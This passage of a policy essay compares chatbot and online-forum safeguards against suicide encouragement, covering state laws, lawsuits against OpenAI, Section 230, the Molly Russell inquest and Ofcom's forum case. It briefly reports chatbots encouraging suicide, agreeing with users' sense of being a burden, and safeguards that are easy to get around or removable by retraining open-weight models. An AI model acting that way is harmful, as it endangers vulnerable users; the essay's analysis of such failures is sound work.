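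A better approach is for clinicians to label a sample of real chat messages using the scale's definitions, and for the company to test its classifier against those labels. The evidence would then come from the setting where the company uses the method.

A stricter reading would require proof that detection helps users, for example by leading more of them to contact a helpline. Very few companies could meet that standard today.

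Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, objects that no scalable, universally validated method can predict a person's suicidal intent outside clinical care. That is true, but the laws mostly concern what users express. Her concern about passive ideation is more serious. In one test she describes, a user wrote of wondering about death without any thought of how or when. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

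A company could demonstrate compliance with a file that contains:

- its definition of suicidal ideation, with examples of messages that do and do not count
- sensitivity and specificity on real messages that clinicians have labelled, with separate results for indirect hints and for minors
- checks of randomly chosen conversations that the classifier did not flag
- new results after each major change to the chatbot or the classifier

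Tobey and colleagues report that, under draft rules in Colorado, the attorney general would consider how well a company tests, monitors, corrects and documents its safeguards on sexual content and emotional dependence. Courts could use similar factors to judge a suicide protocol.

### What a published protocol tells the public

Anthropic has published a protocol of the kind SB 243 requires. The short document covers Claude's classifier and crisis banner, as well as internal procedures for concerns raised in other ways, such as a report from another user. In those cases, staff assess how specific and imminent the danger is.

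The protocol's "Evidence-based Methods" section cites in-house expertise, outside partners, "evidence-based frameworks" and industry best practice. It names no clinical scale or study to support its detection method, and it gives no threshold, error rate or number of referrals. A parent can learn from it that Claude has a detection system, but not how often the system misses suicidal users.

This may well be enough under SB 243, which requires only "details" of the protocol. Companies have some reason to keep exact thresholds private, since users could try to stay below them. That does not justify withholding sensitivity and specificity, which would be of little help to a user trying to avoid detection.

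The referral counts due in 2027 will be of limited use for judging how well a system detects users at risk. Suppose again that 1,500 of a million users are at risk and that a classifier has a specificity of 99%. With a sensitivity of 95%, it would produce 11,410 referrals and miss 75 people. With a sensitivity of 60%, it would produce 10,885 referrals and miss 600. The second system misses eight times as many people, but its count is only 5% lower. The state would need error rates from a labelled sample to tell the two apart.

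SB 1119 will add independent audits, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots. Companies will have to publish a summary of the results, but the full report will stay confidential even if the attorney general obtains it.

### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

Most lawsuits over deaths rely on older law, including product liability. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Courts have been much more reluctant to impose liability for words. The parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to the musician Ozzy Osbourne sued him and his record company. In 1988 a California appeals court dismissed the suit, holding that the First Amendment protected the lyrics. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a state ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it.

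Unlike a song, a chatbot's reply responds to one person, who may have just said they are in danger. This makes it easier to argue that some replies assist a suicide rather than merely express an idea. But people have a right to receive information, and a broad rule against discussing suicide could suppress fiction, history and supportive conversations.

In the best-known ruling so far, Judge Anne Conway rejected the free-speech defence at an early stage of Megan Garcia's case. She allowed the product claims to continue where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check easily counts as a defect in the app, but it is harder to classify a claim that a character should never have written a particular sentence.

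The ruling does not bind other courts, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it. Companies could also try to avoid product liability by arguing, as OpenAI does about ChatGPT, that a chatbot is a service.

### Does Section 230 protect chatbot companies?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. This is why a forum is usually not liable for its members' posts. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create.

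ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, so on a natural reading Section 230 does not protect them. A chatbot usually composes new sentences instead of showing text that someone else wrote, as a search engine does. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at a 2023 hearing, when he suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the law's protection. A company could still argue that its chatbot is like a search engine because the model learned from other people's writing and only answers what the user asks.

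Character.AI is a harder case because its users write the descriptions of many characters. If a user designs a cruel character and the company's model writes its messages, the user and the company have both contributed to those messages. Conway did not settle this, because the companies had not relied on Section 230 when they asked her to dismiss Garcia's case.

### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. Florida had sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that British Columbia sued in September.

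The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They cite dangerous medical advice, replies that promoted or assisted suicide and violence, and safeguards that were easy to get around. They also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data and to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Iowa makes a separate claim about tests of autonomous AI agents.

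These claims could avoid some of the difficulties the families face. A state that alleges deception can focus on what OpenAI told parents, without having to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements about its product. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a consumer protection case about whether its platforms were safe for children. The Hawaii legislature cited that verdict when it passed its chatbot law.

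OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections in the model, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI does nothing for teenagers, but a weaker one to the charge of deception, because recently added protections cannot show that earlier safety claims were true.

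### Could strict duties lead to more hard stops?

A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to end every conversation about suicide, because a hard stop is easy to defend in court. Vague rules strengthen that incentive. Gluck told the Associated Press that New York's new law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". SB 1119 will require measures against encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and a cautious lawyer might apply that to a kind reply in a crisis.

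Hanson notes that none of the state laws sets a threshold for ending a chat. Oregon requires companies to provide further help when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, which suggests that the conversation should continue. But the laws generally don't forbid ending a chat, and a refusal with a helpline number would probably satisfy most referral duties. Legislators could reduce the incentive to end chats by giving some legal protection to companies that follow a tested protocol for continuing the conversation. Hanson also wants clearer legal protection for companies, and human review of cases that models may miss.

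SB 1119 limits each session to one hour by default and has no explicit exception for a crisis, so a teenager who first mentions suicide after 58 minutes could lose the chat two minutes later. California should clarify that a company may extend the session until it has connected the teenager to a person.

### Do the laws reduce privacy?

To detect suicidal thoughts, a company has to make inferences about a user's mental health. Hanson notes that Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of such inferred health data, so a company may face one law that requires detection and another that limits it. Testing a classifier also requires real conversations, and people who refuse to share theirs may be the ones the classifier most often misses.

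SB 1119 requires companies to keep some records of serious self-harm or risk for at least three years. A family may need those records to find out what happened, but a teenager who has recovered may want them deleted.

Much of this conflict is avoidable. A company can use a classifier to score a message without permanently storing the score, and the annual reports California requires must leave out personal information. Companies can limit long-term storage to the serious cases the law describes and ask for consent before using other chats in tests.

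Age checks raise a separate privacy problem. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer a method that does not need a government ID and delete the age data after the check. SB 1119 allows a company to skip the checks if it gives every user the protections for children. This works well for suicide safeguards, which burden adults little, but adults would also be subject to the time limits.

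Smaller companies also object to the cost. The American Innovators Network complained that SB 1119 would disproportionately burden startups, according to California Assembly staff. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audits until 2032. This lowers their costs, but it may also exempt many companion apps, the kind of chatbot that did worst in the crisis-stage test.

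## Is it harder to stop people in chat communities from encouraging suicide?

Encouragement of suicide is in most respects harder to stop in a human chat community, such as a forum, server or group chat, because the members write it and the company only hosts it. The company has to judge what thousands of strangers write, usually after other members have read it. A chatbot company can check its model's replies before a user sees them, and can change the model for everyone at once. This advantage depends on the company controlling the model and using that control, and it helps much less with recognising that somebody is in danger.

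### How communities handle suicidal messages

Most communities combine several methods. Members report posts that worry them, and software flags posts that contain certain words or that a classifier scores as risky. Moderators, often volunteers, then reply to a post, edit it or delete it. On larger platforms, paid staff review serious cases and can ban an account or contact emergency services.

Moderators can read a post before or after it appears. Marshall, Caton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums*, studied three British forums with different approaches. On one, for people aged 10 to 25, trained and paid moderators review everything before it goes live. On the other two, moderators typically work in the daytime, so a dangerous post could stay up overnight.

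A small forum can check every message before it appears. The forum of ReachOut.com, an Australian mental health service for young people, received 1,063 messages from ordinary members in its busiest week during one study. At a minute each, a moderator could read them all in about 18 hours. But members would wait longer for replies, and no staff could check every message on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

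Software can at least put urgent posts first. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) describes a classifier added to the ReachOut forum to sort messages into four levels of urgency. Before the launch, moderators took a median of 2 hours 23 minutes to answer a message at the highest level, "crisis". The median fell to 47 minutes after the launch, and to 29 minutes once moderators had been trained to use the system.

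The share of crisis messages that moderators answered hardly changed, going from 80.6% to 81.6%. In the last period, moderators did not reply to 59 of 320 crisis messages. Some of those 59 may not have been real crises, since the classifier assigned the labels, and other members may have answered some of them. The faster replies may not be entirely due to the classifier. After Milne and colleagues allowed for how many moderators and members were active, they found no significant effect on crisis messages, though the whole study included only 739 of them.

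The classifier was also fairly weak at separating urgent messages from the rest, with an F1 score of 0.60. If it made as many false alarms as misses, it missed four in ten urgent messages. It was trained on fewer than 1,000 examples, and a current language model would probably do much better.

These figures measure how fast moderators reply, not how fast they remove harmful content. *Case study of posts before and after a suicide* examined a 2010 thread on a general Swedish forum in which a member announced a suicide attempt. Participants posted 638 messages over about five and a half hours before a moderator closed the thread. It reopened the next day and drew another 3,400 messages. In earlier cases of this kind, other participants had seriously doubted that the person meant it. One thread can't establish a typical removal time, but it shows that a large audience doesn't guarantee a quick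 response.

A banned member may open a new account. The best-known research on bans concerns hate speech. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied Reddit's closure of two hateful groups and found that many of their members left the site, while those who stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two other Reddit communities to new websites. Both became much less active, but one also became more hostile. Bans probably reduce suicide encouragement too, but even one person who returns can seriously harm a vulnerable member through private messages.

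### Relief and harm in peer-support forums

A forum could avoid much of this by forbidding any talk of suicide, but many members would lose something they value. *A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm and suicidal behaviour in young people* (2017) found 14 articles on support forums. Nine reported benefits and five reported both benefits and harms. The nine came from only five independent studies, most of low or medium quality, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. One of the better studies found that suicidal thoughts decreased after people used a forum, but it could not show that the forum caused the decrease.

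Lobban, Caton and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health*, surveyed 791 users of seven British forums and repeated the survey after six and twelve weeks. Anxiety fell by only about a third of a point between surveys, on a scale that runs to 21. The study had no comparison group, and more than half of the users had dropped out by the end. The interviews are more informative. People said they felt understood and less ashamed, and that helping others gave them a sense of purpose. When moderators were slow or insensitive, some members felt unheard or too responsible for other members' safety.

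Randomised trials would give a clearer answer, but they are rare. *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health* explains that researchers can't control who uses an existing forum without disrupting it, and that building an active new one for a trial is slow and expensive. The effect of forums on suicide risk is therefore about as uncertain as the effect of chatbots.

In the survey by Marshall and colleagues, 22% of 504 users said posts on their forum had distressed them, and 26% thought talking about their mental health there might make them feel worse. But 56% felt safe posting about their own experiences. The published figures combine the three forums, so we can't tell from them whether checking every post before it appears reduces distress. Checking doesn't catch everything, because a member of the youth forum said moderators sometimes missed unhelpful comments and took them down when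 members pointed them out.

Moderators also have to interpret what they read. Suppose a girl writes that she can't go on, and another member answers, "I feel like that every night." The reply may make her feel understood for the first time, or it may be one more message telling her that nothing gets better. Someone else might write the same words to mock her. The moderator has to guess which it is from a username and a few earlier posts.

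British law makes it a crime to intentionally encourage suicide, so a platform there has to consider what the writer meant. When Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, announced a fine against a suicide forum, it gave the example of a user who tells someone to go ahead after that person has posted about taking their own life. Few people would find that case difficult, but shared despair is much harder to judge and is probably more common on a support forum than open cruelty.

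Most replies to suicidal posts may well be kind. *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025) compared replies to different kinds of suicidal post and found the most positive language in replies to people who felt they were a burden, a belief chatbots are prone to agree with. But counting positive words can't show whether the replies helped, because a reply that encourages suicide, such as "everyone will be happier soon", would also count as positive.

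Strict moderation can also hurt the person it's meant to protect. One forum user, already distressed about eating, got an email from a moderator about breaking a rule, felt like a child being told off at school, and became far more upset. Another described a better approach, where the moderator explains that the forum doesn't allow that kind of post, asks if the person is okay, and offers help. A chatbot's hard stop could also sound like a punishment.

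### What the work does to moderators

*Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* (Robinson, Booth and colleagues, 2025) drew on nine published papers, five training manuals, and interviews with 13 moderators and five senior staff. Moderators found the work rewarding when they saw members supporting one another, but were distressed by having to remove a post from somebody who needed to talk, even when leaving it up might have harmed others.

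Anonymity makes people more willing to disclose painful things, but a moderator who reads about a suicidal crisis may have no way to find the person or learn afterwards whether they are safe. Some moderators also worry about saying the wrong thing. Repeated exposure to these crises can dull their reactions, which is bad for them and for the members who rely on them to notice danger.

The interviews suggest practical ways to protect moderators, such as warning new ones about what they will read, pairing them with experienced colleagues, and supervising them regularly. They don't show how many moderators become unwell. Robinson and colleagues also advise moderators not to reply to everything immediately, because a quick official answer can stop members from helping each other.

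Even with classifiers, chatbot companies need people to read the worst conversations, and this work can be upsetting. A company that sends more flagged conversations to human review will expose more reviewers to this strain.

### Forums that favour suicide, and groups that coerce minors

Ordinary moderation depends on the people who run a community wanting to stop encouragement of suicide, but on a pro-suicide forum they may be promoting it. *Internet Pathways in Suicidality*, a review of the research, describes how supporters of such sites see themselves as defending a right to die against society's values. This opposition gives them an identity and holds the group together.

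Members also use these forums for company. In one study that the review covers, Baker and Fortune interviewed ten regular users of self-injury and suicide forums, who described finding empathy, fellowship and ways to cope. Ten people who chose to keep using the forums are not a representative sample, and the study could not include anyone who had died, but their accounts help explain why people stay. A teenager may find warmer replies than they get elsewhere in the same place as dangerous information, so a filter that screens for cruelty would miss much of the danger.

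Some networks also force young people to hurt themselves. The FBI warns that these networks target minors and use threats, blackmail and manipulation to make them produce images of self-harm or sexual abuse, and in some cases to push them towards suicide. Members then use the images to keep control of the victim. By February 2026 the FBI was investigating more than 350 people, and all 56 of its field offices were involved. The Washington Times (2026) reports that offshoots of these networks operate under different names on social media, gaming apps and messaging services.

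Moderation alone can't stop this abuse. A banned abuser still has the images and can contact the victim somewhere else. A frightened teenager is also unlikely to press the report button. Stopping it often requires the police, and an adult the teenager can tell without fear of punishment.

### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 from an act of self-harm after viewing a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. At the 2022 inquest, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that this material probably harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way", The Independent reported. He also named her depression in his conclusion, so he did not treat the platforms as the only cause.

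Walker said some of the material portrayed self-harm and suicide as the inevitable result of a condition nobody could recover from. He also said Molly had turned to celebrities online for help, without realising they were unlikely to reply. So there were failures both to notice her distress and to limit what she saw.

Walker's *Molly Russell* (2022), a formal report on preventing future deaths, went to the British government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. According to BBC News' *Molly Russell*, his six recommendations included separate platforms for children and adults and a review of the sites' algorithms. The companies did not have to adopt his recommendations, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they had to reply by 8 December 2022, either setting out what they would do or explaining why they would do nothing.

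The inquest weakens the argument that a platform can do little because other people write the posts. Users wrote what Molly saw, but a platform's software helps select which posts a child sees, and how many. The company controls that software as fully as a chatbot company controls its model. It can stop recommending posts about self-harm to all teenagers at once, without knowing what each writer meant.

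### Ofcom's case against a suicide forum

Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom the power to fine a site whose users encourage suicide. Ofcom's first investigation under the Act concerned a suicide forum run from the United States, which Ofcom does not name. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up by Molly Russell's family, links the forum to more than 130 deaths in Britain. This link doesn't show how much the forum contributed to each death, but several coroners have mentioned the forum in their reports.

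| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Ofcom opens its investigation |
| 1 July 2025 | The forum blocks visitors with British internet addresses |
| 4 November 2025 | Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, reports a copy of the site that people in Britain can still open |
| 13 May 2026 | Ofcom fines the forum's provider £950,000 |
| 12 June 2026 | The deadline for payment passes |
| 20 July 2026 | Ofcom announces that it has no legal routes left |

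Ofcom found illegal suicide content on the forum throughout the investigation, and some of it had been there for years. The provider had pinned or reposted many of these posts itself, so a better way to report them would have achieved little.

The provider argued that British rules did not apply to it, then blocked British visitors but showed them a message about ways around the block. It removed the message after Ofcom intervened. Samaritans found a copy of the site, its third version, which went offline soon after Ofcom contacted the provider. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), registered users in Britain could still get in without a VPN when Ofcom imposed the fine in May.

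The forum later closed that gap too. Ofcom (2026) says the vast majority of people in Britain can no longer open the site without a VPN, though a very small number of registered users still can for technical reasons. The forum is still available outside Britain.

The block also ended Ofcom's chance of getting a court to order internet providers to cut off the site. A court can do this only while a site is breaking the rules, and the forum had stopped breaking them for British users. An unpaid fine is not enough to get an order. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* that campaigners condemned the decision to stop there. They have reason to worry, since the forum could remove the block at any time and Ofcom would then have to act again.

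The provider had not paid the fine by July. In October, Ofcom told a parliamentary committee that it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Most of the others are small foreign companies with no assets in Britain to seize. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) presents this as an admission of defeat, but Byrne is an American lawyer who has sued Ofcom over another site.

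Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested changing the law so that courts could make an order in advance that blocks a site if it reopens to British users, extend an order to new copies of a site without another hearing, and block sites that don't pay their fines. These changes would fix the gaps that this case exposed, but people could still use a VPN to reach blocked sites.

Ofcom did get major search engines to remove their links to the forum, so a teenager in Britain is now much less likely to come across it by accident. But this took 15 months for one forum in one country.

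### The two problems compared

| Question | Chatbot run by the company that controls its model | Human chat community |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the harmful words? | The company's model | Members, often anonymous |
| Can the company check them before anyone reads them? | Yes, at the cost of some delay | On a small forum, but rarely in live chat |
| Does one fix reach every conversation? | Yes, and so does one mistake | Only for software, such as filters and recommendations |
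| Can the company test behaviour beforehand? | Yes, in thousands of simulated conversations | It can test its filters but not its members |
| Does the writer try to get round the rules? | Not usually, though a user may | Yes, with new words, accounts or sites |
| What does encryption hide? | Usually nothing from the company | Every message, if the chat is end-to-end encrypted |

A forum that deletes a post by mistake silences a person who may have been asking for help, so it has more reason to hesitate than a chatbot company does. If it leaves the post up, Section 230 usually protects it from liability in the United States. A chatbot company can block a reply if a classifier finds that it makes suicide sound attractive. The company doesn't need to know what the model meant, and blocking the reply doesn't silence anyone.

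Companies can also change a chatbot quickly. In Anthropic's tests, the claude.ai system prompt alone made Claude respond far better in conversations about suicide. No forum can improve its members' behaviour that much by editing a page of text. But a bad change reaches users just as fast. The Raine family's lawyers blame changes to OpenAI's rules that would have applied to every ChatGPT user, while a careless moderator affects only one forum.

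Chatbot companies also have the advantage of being able to test their products in advance. SAFE-Teen tested chatbots at length without involving any teenagers, whereas nobody can find out in advance how the members of a new forum will answer its first suicidal post. Tests miss some failures, especially in very long conversations, but a company can correct the ones it finds before anyone gets hurt.

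People in chat communities also try to get around enforcement, whereas a chatbot doesn't switch accounts when software blocks its reply. If a platform blocks a word, members invent another, and if it closes a group, they move to a new one.

Only the people in an end-to-end encrypted chat can read it, so the platform can't run a classifier on the messages and has to rely on someone in the chat to report them. Reporting works reasonably well in a group where one member turns cruel, but very badly when an abuser is blackmailing a teenager, because the teenager is the only other person in the chat and is afraid to report anything. The platform may still notice suspicious patterns, such as an adult's account that contacts dozens of children. Encryption seldom prevents a company from checking chatbot conversations, because most chatbots run on the company's own servers, which have to process the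 text in readable form.

### Where chatbots are not easier

On an open forum, another member can contradict a cruel reply, report it, or send the person a kind message. Bystanders don't always help, as the Swedish thread shows, but a private chatbot conversation has none, and only the company's own checks can take their place. According to the complaint, ChatGPT discouraged Adam Raine from leaving a sign for someone to find, and nobody else was in the conversation to object.

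A chatbot's replies are also more personal than most forum posts, because it may have months of detail about a teenager's family, fears and habits, while a forum member usually knows only what someone has posted. The chatbot answers within seconds at any hour, and few forum members could keep up with someone who writes as often as Adam did in his last weeks.

Companies also have to use the control they have over what their chatbots say. The companion apps in the crisis-stage test often encouraged suicide, although their makers could have checked every word. A youth forum where moderators read each post before it appears is very likely safer than an app like that.

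#### Models that anyone can download

The advantage shrinks further with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with some technical skill can retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses. The developer also can't make whoever runs it add a classifier or a crisis banner, and can't recall or repair copies after a failure. Regulators face a similar problem with the suicide forum's mirror sites, except that a copy on a home computer has no web address to block.

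An open-weight model is not necessarily dangerous without a classifier. The four small open models that An and colleagues tested gave few unsafe replies. But the test used single prompts, so it is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a long conversation with a suicidal teenager, or after someone has retrained it.

Few teenagers are likely to set up a model themselves. They are more likely to use one through a small companion app whose maker downloaded it. That maker can add a free classifier such as Llama Guard. If it doesn't, an app store can remove the app or a payment company can stop processing its payments. A regulator would then be pursuing many small companies, some of them abroad, much as Ofcom does.

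#### Characters that users create

Some companion apps let users write the characters. Someone who wants to promote suicide could write a character that encourages it, so the company has to review character descriptions much as a forum reviews posts. Checking the descriptions is not enough, because a harmless description can still produce a harmful character.

The company's model still writes every reply, and an output classifier can check every character's replies. In the crisis-stage test, Character.AI's friend character did about as badly as its bully character, which ran on the same model. The evidence is limited because only three characters were tested, but it suggests that the company would gain more by fixing the shared model than by searching for cruel characters.

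It is true that chatbots are easier to stop from encouraging suicide than people are when a company runs its own model and is willing to slow down or block replies. The claim is weakly supported for small apps built on someone else's model, and it is not true for a copy of a model that someone has deliberately made harmful.

### Recognising a person at risk

A company has to judge text to prevent encouragement, but recognising that someone is in danger means working out how they feel from what they choose to write. Control over a model helps much less with that. The ReachOut classifier struggled to pick out urgent posts, and chatbots in SAFE-Teen often failed to respond to indirect hints.

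A forum's moderators can also check what the people around a member write, which is evidence a chatbot lacks. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) found that, for users in its at-risk group, death-related language was more common in posts by their closest contacts (2.9%) than in their own posts (1.8%). A classifier that covered only a member's own posts would miss this. But it would be unfair to treat someone as suicidal because of what their friends write, so the signal is better used to prompt a kind question than to trigger an alert.

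Members may also notice a change that software would miss, such as a regular who stops joking or says goodbye in an odd way. But a chatbot can ask what the person meant straight away, while on a forum the person may have logged off by the time anyone asks.

Once a person is recognised as at risk, someone still has to reach them. A moderator on an anonymous forum may have only a username and a way to send private messages. A chatbot company may have an email address, a payment record or a parent's linked account, but it often can't tell who is using the account.

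Marshall and colleagues note that only a minority of the people who view forums post on them. A suicidal teenager can read other people's despairing posts for months without writing anything a moderator could assess, whereas a chatbot user has to write something to get an answer.
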